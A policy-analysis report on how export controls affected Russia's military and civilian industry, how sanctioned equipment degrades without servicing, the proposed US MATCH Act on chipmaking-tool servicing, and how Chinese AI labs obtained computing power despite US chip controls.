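Other small suppliers followed a similar pattern. Malaysia's exports of bearings and optical parts peaked at $20 million in the same August, then fell to less than $1 million in most months of 2025. The EU tightened its checks on re-exports in 2024, and Holod reports that third-country trade in the 42 categories fell from $58 million a month to $7 million. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modeling study from the Bank of Finland, also concludes that restrictions on third countries reduced Russia's imports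 of critical technology.

None of these channels was a large part of Russia's supply. Even India's August peak equaled only about 13 percent of Russia's average monthly high-priority imports in 2023. China is the more important test, and the evidence there is mixed. KSE's combined figures fall in 2024, which would fit Chinese banks becoming more careful. But China remained the largest supplier, and the prices Chinese suppliers charged Russia did not immediately jump after the executive order.

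### What Russia paid

Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that Russia paid more for sanctioned goods even when it bought them from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Prices of export-controlled goods sent from China to Russia rose by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere (The Moscow Times, 2025). Across 14 supplier countries, the average rise was 75 percent, while other goods became no more expensive, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

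Ball bearings show how a higher import bill can hide a lower supply. Between 2021 and 2024 the value of China's exports to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, as Fortune (2025) reports. The price of each bearing therefore doubled:

1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.0

The same problem affects the whole list. If all prices had risen by 75 percent, an unchanged import bill would have bought 43 percent fewer goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock instead compare Russia's prices with world market prices, and find that Russia paid a markup of less than 50 percent for most of the war. A 50 percent markup would mean a third fewer goods for the same money. Both results are crude, because customs categories mix cheap and expensive products and Russia may have started buying better ones. Still, they suggest that imports recovered considerably less in quantity than in dollars in 2023.

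The markup on Chinese goods was far larger. By 2025 Russia was paying about 300 percent more than China's other customers. The smaller figure for all suppliers uses a different benchmark, the world price. Russia already paid some of the Chinese markup before the war, so the controls did not cause all of it. The markup spiked briefly in early 2022 but began to rise steadily only in 2023, once Russian buyers had come to depend on China.

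A government at war will usually pay the higher price for missile parts and let someone else go without.

### Missiles and other weapons

According to the Kyiv School of Economics, Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and about 115 a month by the end of 2023. Hilgenstock and colleagues cite research that found limits on military output in 2022, so the controls may have slowed some production that year. Within two years, the missile totals no longer showed any such effect, although Russia might have built even more with unrestricted supplies.

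Missiles are hard to starve of chips because they need so few. Russia imported $2.3 billion of chips from the high-priority list in 2023, or about $190 million a month. Suppose each missile used $100,000 worth, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then 115 missiles would use:

115 × $100,000 / $190 million ≈ 6% of the monthly imports

On those assumptions, if the government supplied missile factories first, a control would have to remove about 94 percent of the supply before they ran short. But a missile may depend on one particular model of chip, so the factories could run short sooner if that model stopped arriving.

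Makers of other military electronics also rely on middlemen. Companies connected with the maker of Pole-21, a system that jams satellite navigation, obtained more than $6.4 million of Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean equipment and parts in 2024 and early 2025, according to Finance.ua's *рф отримала понад $6,4 млн критично важливого обладнання*. The largest item was circuit boards from Taiwan, worth $3.18 million. Drone makers can buy more openly from China. The Cipher Brief reports that China exported a record 328,000 miles of fiber-optic cable to Russia in one month. Some Russian drones trail such cable so that the enemy cannot jam their signals.

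The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) finds that rapid growth in Russian arms production is mostly confined to ammunition, precision weapons, drones and electronic warfare. It says the rest of the arms industry follows the civilian economy with a lag of one to two years, and it expected arms production to stagnate in 2026. Estonia is a determined opponent of Russia, so its forecast deserves some caution, but its findings suggest that Russia protected a few urgent programs at the expense of others.

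### Machine tools

Controls on machine tools had the best chance of doing lasting damage, because Russia had bought the overwhelming majority of its computer-controlled machines from the sanctioning countries, which include the world's leading makers. But machine tools and their components are the only class on the high-priority list whose imports rose even in the official statistics of Russia's partners. Risinger and Hilgenstock show that Russian buyers moved to Chinese suppliers in 2022 and 2023 as they expanded arms production. The price markup settled near 300 percent in 2025.

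Russia also imported $292 million worth of machines from its main Western suppliers in the first ten months of 2023, 33 percent more than before the sanctions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, citing an earlier KSE study. More than 82 percent came from Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

Some European firms never fully left Russia. *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) identified 27 whose subsidiaries still supply Russian arms makers with goods ranging from lubricants to complete machining centers. Those companies had a combined turnover of about €1.62 billion between 2022 and 2025.

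Any damage to Russia's machine supply is therefore more likely to be in quality than in number. Chinese machines may be less precise than the German and Japanese ones they replaced, or may wear out sooner. The trade figures don't measure precision or durability, and lower precision might affect only the most demanding parts.

### Cars and the rest of civilian industry

Car factories suffered much more than missile factories. Russia produced about 3,700 passenger cars in May 2022, 97 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Rosstat, the Russian statistics agency. Output for the whole year was about 450,000, a third of the 2021 figure. In June 2022 AvtoVAZ, the largest carmaker, resumed production of its Lada Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it lacked the imported parts.

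Export controls caused only part of this collapse. Renault and other foreign carmakers left Russia in the same months, taking their models and supply networks with them. Production partly recovered in 2023 and 2024 but remained well below its 2021 level. A car needs thousands of parts, and carmakers had no priority over arms factories for scarce chips. The loss of foreign parts affected airlines more slowly because they could keep flying the jets they already had.

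Elsewhere in industry the damage was milder and took longer to appear. Manufacturing output in November 2025 was 1 percent lower than a year earlier, although industries that support the war were still growing, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Knobel and Firanchuk (2025), in *Preliminary Results of Russia's Foreign Trade in 2025*, found that imports of investment goods, the equipment that companies buy to expand or modernize, fell in the first ten months of 2025. *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (KSE Institute, 2026) still described the economy as stagnant in August 2026.

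It is difficult to say how much of this slowdown the controls caused, because the war also takes workers and money away from civilian factories, and other sanctions limit Russia's access to finance. Equipment imports rose again in 2026 after their earlier fall. Kommersant reports that total imports grew by 15 percent in the first nine months of the year, with machinery and equipment contributing most of the growth. Trade with China, which had shrunk in 2025, was on course to reach a record high, according to BOFIT (2026).

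Russia is importing more machinery but has fewer suppliers to choose from. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) describes China as the main source of goods the Russian arms industry can no longer buy in the West, including machine tools, microelectronics, optics and drone parts. A Russian factory that wants to modernize must now mostly buy what China is willing to sell, at the price China sets.

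### The lag on each measure

The lags below start on 24 February 2022.

| Measure | Lag until a clear loss | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imports from sanctioning countries | Weeks | No recovery by 2023 |
| All high-priority imports, in dollars | Weeks | Recovery by September 2022, possible second fall in 2024 |
| Price markup on Chinese goods | About a year, after a brief early spike | About 300 percent in 2025 |
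| Car production | 3 months or less | Partial recovery |
| Arms production outside the priority areas | About four years, if the Estonian forecast is right | Stagnation |
| Chip imports | No lasting loss | Estimated imports above the pre-war level |
| Machine tool imports | No lasting loss | Higher imports at much higher prices |
| Missile production | No lasting loss | More than doubled by the end of 2023 |

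Chip imports, machine tool imports and missile production, the measures closest to what the sanctioning governments wanted to stop, never showed lasting damage. Russia's leaders could decide who went short, and they chose carmakers and other civilian buyers. Missile factories had first claim on scarce parts, so an estimate based on total imports would have wrongly predicted trouble for them within a few months of the invasion.

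## How fast installed equipment wears out without parts and servicing

After a government stops a rival from buying new machines, the ones the rival already owns keep running until something breaks that nobody can fix. The decline is usually slow, because owners collect spares, strip some machines to repair others and find new mechanics. Iran was still flying American fighters 35 years after the United States stopped supplying parts for them. Chipmaking tools may fail much sooner because they need constant servicing by their makers, while AI chips need far less.

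### A simple model of attrition

The simplest model assumes that each machine has the same chance of failing for good in any given month, however old it is:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of machines at the start, N(t) is the number still working after t years, and λ is the yearly rate of loss. In one large cluster, Nvidia's H100 chips developed faults at a rate of about 9.1 percent a year. If every fault were permanent, the owner would keep 96 percent of the chips after six months and 83 percent after two years:

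e^(−0.091 × 0.5) ≈ 0.96

e^(−0.091 × 2) ≈ 0.83

| Yearly rate of loss | Left after six months | Left after two years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 9.1% | 96% | 83% | 63% |
| 28% | 87% | 57% | 25% |

Spare parts delay the decline. If 9.1 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster fail each year, the operator needs about 760 replacements a month, so 5,000 spares would keep the cluster at full size for six or seven months.

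Stripping machines for parts, which mechanics call cannibalization, can help even more. Suppose 100 machines each have ten essential parts, and each type of part fails at 2 percent a year. Without repairs, a machine stops at its first failure, so the fleet shrinks at 20 percent a year and only 67 machines work after two years. But by then only about four parts of each type have failed. If mechanics can move parts freely between machines, 92 machines would still work even if eight parts of one type had failed.

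The model works badly for parts that wear out on a schedule. A jet engine needs an overhaul after a certain number of flights, and the laser in a lithography machine also wears out with use. Stripping some machines for parts to keep others running gains little time if the parts all reach their limit together. The months-of-cover formula works better for these parts.

### Iran's American fighters

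Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States between 1976 and 1978. American technicians left during the revolution, and the US government stopped military supplies in November 1979, after Iranian students seized its embassy in Tehran. Iran still flew the F-14 throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988.

Outside estimates of the later fleet disagree. The magazine *Combat Aircraft* counted 44 F-14s in 2009, *Aviation Week* put the number in working order at 19 in early 2013, and FlightGlobal listed 28 in service in 2014. A fall from 79 to 28 over 35 years gives a rate of loss of:

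λ = ln(79 / 28) / 35 ≈ 0.03

The *Aviation Week* figure implies that Iran lost about 4 percent of its F-14s a year. At 9.1 percent a year, it would have had about three left by 2014. Both rates include aircraft lost in combat and accidents, so wear alone removed fewer.

The number of Iranian F-14s in service overstates how many could fly on a given day, because some may have been unfit to fly and mechanics grounded others for parts. Iran also couldn't replace the long-range Phoenix missiles that had made the F-14 so valuable, so it adapted the Hawk, an American ground-launched missile, as a partial substitute.

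Smuggled parts helped keep Iran's F-14s flying. The US Navy flew F-14s until 2006, so there was a large stock of parts, and some reached Iran through buyers of American military surplus. The Pentagon did not suspend sales of surplus F-14 parts until early 2007, more than 27 years after the original cut-off. A target country with rarer equipment would find fewer parts to smuggle.

### Russia's Western airliners

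Russian airlines had about 980 passenger jets at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and rented 515 of them from foreign companies, according to the aviation data firm Cirium. The European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance within days, and Boeing and Airbus ended their support. Foreign authorities seized 78 jets that were outside Russia. The Russian government let airlines register most of the others in Russia and keep flying them.

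Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021 and 95 million in 2022. The fall was probably due mostly to Russia closing its southern airports and many countries closing their airspace to its airlines, with worn-out aircraft causing little of it. Passenger numbers recovered to about 112 million in 2024, almost three years after the ban.

Russian airlines got parts under sanctions partly by stripping other aircraft and partly by importing through other countries. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, was taking parts from a nearly new Airbus A350 and a Russian-made Superjet. A year later, Reuters used customs records to trace at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts that reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. In April 2023, Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 for repair to Iran, where mechanics had decades of experience with sanctioned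 aircraft.

The newest jets did worst. In October 2024 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that 34 of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, mainly because of their American Pratt & Whitney engines. That implies a far faster decline than Iran's:

λ = ln(66 / 32) / 2.6 ≈ 0.28

Sanctions explain only part of this. A manufacturing defect in the same engines grounded hundreds of aircraft around the world, and Russian airlines reportedly parked some jets to save engine life for the busy season. But Russian airlines, unlike those elsewhere, could not send their engines back to the maker's workshops.

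Safety may also have declined before the fleet shrank. The independent outlet *Novaya Gazeta Europe* counted about 30 percent more aviation incidents in 2024 than in 2023, an increase far larger than the growth in traffic. Individual incidents are hard to attribute to poor maintenance, though. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 had a hydraulic fault, ran short of fuel on the way to another airport, and landed in a Siberian wheat field. Because the fuel shortage contributed, poor maintenance was at most part of the cause. The airline later decided to dismantle the jet for parts.

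### Chinese factories after American engineers left

Chipmaking tools depend on their makers more than aircraft do. ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, which makes tools for depositing and etching the layers of a chip, keep full-time engineers at customers' factories. They calibrate the tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. According to ChinaTalk, a factory probably could not operate without that work.

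American engineers had to stop servicing equipment at China's advanced factories in October 2022. Within days, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US toolmakers KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from the memory maker YMTC. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

Chinese factories can evidently run American deposition, etching and inspection tools for years without American engineers on site. SMIC kept producing chips after the United States restricted servicing of advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, and its 7-nanometer processor appeared in Huawei's new phone less than 11 months later. CXMT has expanded since its American suppliers began withdrawing staff in February 2025.

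But those factories still had Dutch and Japanese help. ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to service tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, even tools their governments would now forbid them to sell. American companies could also supply some parts from plants abroad until late 2024. Nobody has yet tested what happens when American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers all withdraw from a working Chinese factory.

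The damage might first appear in the quality of the chips. A lithography machine that has drifted slightly out of alignment still prints wafers, but more of the chips on them fail. SMIC is especially vulnerable because its repeated exposures have to line up with one another. Its method yields about 40 percent working chips compared with the usual 80 percent, according to industry insiders whom the Hindustan Times cites. In the standard yield formula, doubling the number of defects squares the yield:

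0.40² = 0.16

0.80² = 0.64

On those assumptions, SMIC would lose 60 percent of its good chips while every machine was still running, so counting working machines would not reveal the loss. An ordinary factory would lose only 20 percent.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, is intended to end the Dutch and Japanese servicing. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers on 2 April 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they missed it, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies, using the foreign direct product rule or its control over American components.

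As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would ban more than repairs. It defines servicing to include remote help, calibration, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. The ban would cover any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei as the companies the bill singles out. Foreign-owned factories already in China would be exempt.

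Press accounts disagree about the deadline because versions of the bill set different ones. Most give 150 days, as in the original bill and the Senate's version. The Hindustan Times gave eight months in December 2026, which fits the 240 days in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the rewritten text that a House committee took up in April.

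| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Licenses for servicing at covered factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced | 150 days | Up to 90 days | Officials refuse |
| House substitute | 240 days | Up to 60 days | Required, with less clear grounds for refusal |
| Senate version | 150 days | Up to 90 days | Officials refuse |

Tom's Hardware reported that the sponsors softened the servicing ban a few days before the committee met. The House substitute requires a license for servicing but does not directly tell officials to deny one. A later clause about what officials must certify to Congress each year seems to apply the same presumption of denial to servicing as to exports, so a future administration could probably read the text either way.

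The Senate's deadline is also conditional. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm US national security. Officials who wanted to keep negotiating could decline to find that these conditions had been met.

With the extensions, the ban could take eight months to begin under the Senate version and ten under the House's. Chinese factories could use that time to stock up on parts. The drafters evidently expected this, because both House texts require officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent equipment stockpiling. Both House texts would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk calls the resulting controls "almost immutable".

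### Dutch objections and the defense bill

The Dutch government objects to a US bill to curb ASML's exports mainly because the United States would be deciding what a Dutch company may do. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told *Politico* in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to the town where ASML is based. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was working to prevent the bill from passing.

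The Dutch parliament warned in a letter to the US Congress in early December that the MATCH Act could weaken the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, had made a similar argument in October, saying the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology.

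ASML also has a lot of money at stake in China, which it expects to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. IO+ estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue is at risk, and up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales. It also reports that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign firm risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML might be unable to comply with both the sanctions and the decrees.

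Other Europeans have sided with the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another, and French President Emmanuel Macron called the American approach coercion, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*.

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Supporters now want to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. The advocacy group American Compass wrote that senators had reportedly put a stronger version into their package of amendments to that bill. The office of Pete Ricketts, a Senate sponsor, told *The Epoch Times* in late November that it expected the MATCH Act to be included.

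The White House has opposed the MATCH Act, Semafor reported. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, argues that President Trump already has enough power to pressure the Dutch, and that a fixed deadline would weaken his bargaining position. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The allies' opposition could therefore delay or weaken the ban even after Congress has voted for it.

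### Would the tools fail, or would China learn to maintain them?

Supporters of the ban expect serious damage but disagree about how soon it would come. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says that tighter rules on new machines and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years".

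The one-year forecast requires an extraordinary rate of failure. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines. If only ten still worked after a year, the rate of loss would be:

λ = ln(340 / 10) ≈ 3.5

That is nearly 40 times the fault rate of the H100s. The fleet has more than doubled since the end of 2023, so many of its machines are probably new, and random breakdowns could hardly do that much damage. The forecast is more plausible if every machine needs some part that only foreign companies supply and that Chinese factories haven't stockpiled.

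The laser that produces a DUV machine's light may well be the part that limits how long the machine can run without servicing. ASML engineers replace the laser when it wears out, and the new one usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to establish whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers after ASML's engineers had left. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a replacement, and unauthorized makers already sell copies of many other parts. It is unknown whether these products would last as long or work as precisely as the originals.

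Labor would be less of a problem for China. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and companies in the industry often use subcontractors. Those engineers could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer, probably at higher pay. Fujian Jinhua relied on foreign engineers and had no such local workforce. ASML still sends people from abroad for some specialized work, and their knowledge would be harder to replace.

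Critics also expect the ban to help Chinese companies copy the tools. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography equipment. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Owners could already do some of this, but while ASML services their machines, they have a strong reason not to risk losing that service.

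A company can't learn to build a machine just by taking one apart. Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. They are much closer in etching and deposition, so they might replace Tokyo Electron's machines first, although ChinaTalk doubts that they could make enough replacements quickly. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein.

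Neither forecast has a direct precedent. Chinese factories' experience since 2022 is evidence against a general stoppage within a year, while Russia's A320neos show that a fleet dependent on the manufacturer's workshops can lose the use of half its aircraft in less than three years. SMIC's yields would probably start to fall within months, and its output of advanced chips could drop substantially after a year or two. Factories that make older types of chips tolerate more error, so SMIC could take parts from their machines to keep its AI chip lines running.

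All of this concerns the production of new chips. A developer that already has enough chips can train a model even if the factory that made them is idle.

### Faults and permanent losses in AI chips

An AI chip has no moving parts and needs no engineer to recalibrate it, but it runs hot and draws a lot of power. Meta published an unusually detailed record of the resulting faults in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused another 72. Over a full year, that gives:

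(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.091

The other interruptions had causes such as software bugs, network faults and maintenance. The run stopped about every three hours on average, but Meta kept its effective training time above 90 percent. Developers regularly save the state of the model, so after a fault they can replace the affected server and continue from the last saved copy.

Most faults therefore delay work without destroying chips. Kokolis and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), studied two older Meta clusters for 11 months. They found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one and 2.34 in the other. With eight chips in each server, that is about 30 and 11 failures a year per 100 chips. If each failure had destroyed a chip, the first cluster would have lost a quarter of its chips in a year.

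A few bad servers caused a disproportionate share of the failures. When Meta identified and removed them, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14 to 4 percent. A violator could also remove its worst servers, giving up a small part of its cluster to make the rest more reliable.

The 9.1 percent rate is also closer to an upper limit on permanent losses among fairly new chips than to a best estimate, because technicians can often fix a faulty processor by resetting it, reseating it or repairing its circuit board. Memory faults are harder to fix because the HBM sits in the same sealed package as the processor. If all 72 memory faults were permanent and technicians could fix all 148 processor faults, the loss rate would be about 3 percent a year, the same as for Iran's F-14s.

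Meta's record covers less than two months, so it reveals little about old age. New electronics often have a burst of early failures, which would make the yearly rate too high, but chips that have run hot for years may fail more often. Chinese repairers told Reuters in July 2025 that an Nvidia chip in constant use for AI training typically lasts two to five years. An average life of five years corresponds to a yearly rate of 20 percent, and a life of two years to 50 percent:

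| Average life | Left after six months | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 67% |
| 2 years | 78% | 37% |

Repairers see only the chips that break, so their impression of how often chips fail is probably too pessimistic for a well-run data center. It may be more accurate for smuggled or second-hand chips, which can have already had years of heavy use.

### China's repair trade

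Nvidia cannot legally support the banned chips that smugglers have brought into China, so independent workshops repair them instead. Reuters found about a dozen small companies doing this in Shenzhen. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it began accepting AI chips in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was repairing up to 500 a month and had a room with space for 256 servers where it could test repaired chips under realistic conditions. Another company, which began by renting out chips, repaired up to 200 a month.

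At full capacity those two companies alone could repair 8,400 chips a year. At Meta's fault rate, that would cover all the faults in a fleet of about 92,000:

8,400 / 0.091 ≈ 92,000 chips

Workshops that repair Nvidia chips test software, replace fans, trace faults on circuit boards and fix some memory problems. One charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip (about $1,400 to $2,800), far less than the price of a new one. Nvidia says only it and its approved partners can provide the service its customers need. The workshops lack Nvidia's official parts and technical support, so some repairs may not last, but they can take components from chips that are beyond repair.

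Shutting down the chip repair trade would take time to have much effect. Even if nobody repaired any chips and every fault were permanent, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with Meta's fault rate would still have about 96,000 working after six months.

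## Whether and when US chip controls constrained Chinese AI labs

Chinese AI labs kept releasing competitive models for four years after the first US chip controls. By 2025 they were short of chips for serving users, but as of early December 2026 it was hard to name a major Chinese model delayed mainly by a shortage of training chips. Old stockpiles explain only how the labs kept going at first. By 2026, smuggled chips and data centers abroad probably supplied more than half of their computing power.

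### Which chips were on sale

The table shows the best Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers could legally import in each period. The purchase figures are estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), which draws heavily on Epoch AI's data. The A100 figure is the least certain.

| Period | Nvidia chips legally on sale | Estimated purchases | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
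| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to autumn 2023 | A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| April to July 2025 | None of the above | – | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, but China limited imports | Sales did not resume | – |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a license | Few confirmed | – |

The H800 was nearly as good as the H100 for most purposes. There was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the H800 was on sale, according to reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

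The H20 was a much worse deal for training because it had only about 15 percent of an H100's speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 purchases at almost $18 billion, for about 220,000 H100-equivalents:

$18 billion / 220,000 ≈ $82,000 per H100-equivalent

In the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, the manufacturer charged about $25,000 for an H100, and resellers charged perhaps 1.5 to 2 times that. Even at $50,000, a smuggled H100 cost less per unit of training speed than a legal H20. This comparison understates the H20's value to buyers who mainly wanted to serve users, because its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. But the difference in the cost of training speed helps explain why smuggling grew once the H800 was no longer available.

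China caused part of the shortage in 2026. US officials could license H200 sales from January, but in August TrendForce (2026) still found shipments into China highly uncertain. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing wanted companies to buy domestic chips and had withheld approval, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The batch had about as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, more than all the foreign AI chips China had legally bought since 2020.

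### What DeepSeek trained on

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. By mid-2022, before the first controls, High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s. CSIS reports that only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms. DeepSeek later added H800s.

DeepSeek trained V3, its model of December 2024, on H800s. The company reported 2,788,000 chip-hours for the run of about 3×10^24 FLOP. On roughly 2,000 chips, that is about two months:

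2,788,000 / 2,000 ≈ 1,390 hours ≈ 58 days

V3's training run cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting earlier experiments, staff or buying the cluster. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further to reason step by step. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, only four months earlier.

Some analysts doubted that DeepSeek had used only H800s, since it would have had good reason to hide chips it could not legally own. CSIS cites one strong piece of evidence for DeepSeek's account. Many of V3's design features compensate for slow connections between chips, and an H100 cluster would not have needed them. This evidence covers only V3. The research firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least the following chips by early 2025. The conversions use ChinaTalk's figures.

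| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Legally on sale in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025 |

If these numbers are right, a little under half of DeepSeek's computing power predated the October 2023 rule, and more than a third came from chips that no Chinese company could legally import. V3's 2,000 chips were about 7 percent of the total.

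RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that an earlier rule would have made V3 harder to train, because DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which are 6.7 times slower than H100s. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,400 H20s to finish in the same 58 days, and by early 2025 it reportedly had more than twice that many. That estimate optimistically assumes that a cluster nearly seven times as large would run just as efficiently. Even so, a rule that allowed H20s would probably have made the run more expensive without preventing it.

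DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money was never the difficulty, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, 2025). Liang also said that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power as the leaders to get the same results, which he explained by saying that Chinese methods needed twice the computing power and made half as good use of data. The fourfold figure therefore describes a gap in technique, although commentators often cite it as a measure of the chip shortage. V3 probably closed much of that gap.

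### The argument for waiting

In January 2025, Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers, argued that it was too early to tell whether the controls had failed, though many people took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that they had. They dated the first real restriction to October 2023, when the US banned H800 exports to China, and noted that a ban on new chips does not affect data centers already running. US companies had also spent most of 2024 training on chips of the same generation as the H800. Heim and Huang expected the controls to start to matter when American labs moved to better chips and much larger clusters and Chinese labs could not follow.

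The Carnegie Endowment (2025) and RAND made similar arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation estimated that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. Counting from October 2023, the effects of the controls should then have begun to show between October 2025 and October 2026. US officials apparently expected the effect to become clearer as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, became the standard outside China by 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

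A claim that the damage is still on its way can be repeated every year, so these dates are useful. If the argument was right, by late 2026 one would expect:

- China to have a small share of the world's AI computing power;
- its largest training clusters to be well behind American ones;
- Chinese labs to be struggling to serve their users;
- the gap between Chinese and US models to be growing.

Heim and Huang wrote that controls can hurt a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run, because AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power to run finished models for users.

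### What had happened by late 2026

#### Computing power

ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article reached nearly the same number by estimating how much computing power Chinese models need. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China had roughly 14 percent of the total. That fits the prediction of a small share, though an estimate for a single date can't show whether the share was falling.

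The breakdown fits the lag argument much less well.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally before the October 2023 rule took effect | 218,000 | 8% |
| Foreign chips bought legally afterward | 245,000 | 9% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

By 2026, chips from before the October 2023 rule made up only 8 percent of Chinese labs' computing power, so the labs no longer relied on an old stockpile that would eventually wear out. They had added about twelve times as much computing power since the rule, most of it from sources the rule did not reach.

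The estimates for smuggling and rental are also the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times that overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power, while the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at nearly a quarter. Quartz (2026) reported that some Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips for their foreign subsidiaries without the required licenses after the United States stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

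#### The largest clusters

There is little evidence on individual clusters. In early 2025 Heim and Huang compared Chinese data centers that had tens of thousands of chips with American ones under construction that would have hundreds of thousands. A national total of 2.8 million chips isn't enough to work out how many a lab can connect for one run. ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are easy to use in big clusters, because Nvidia won't service them.

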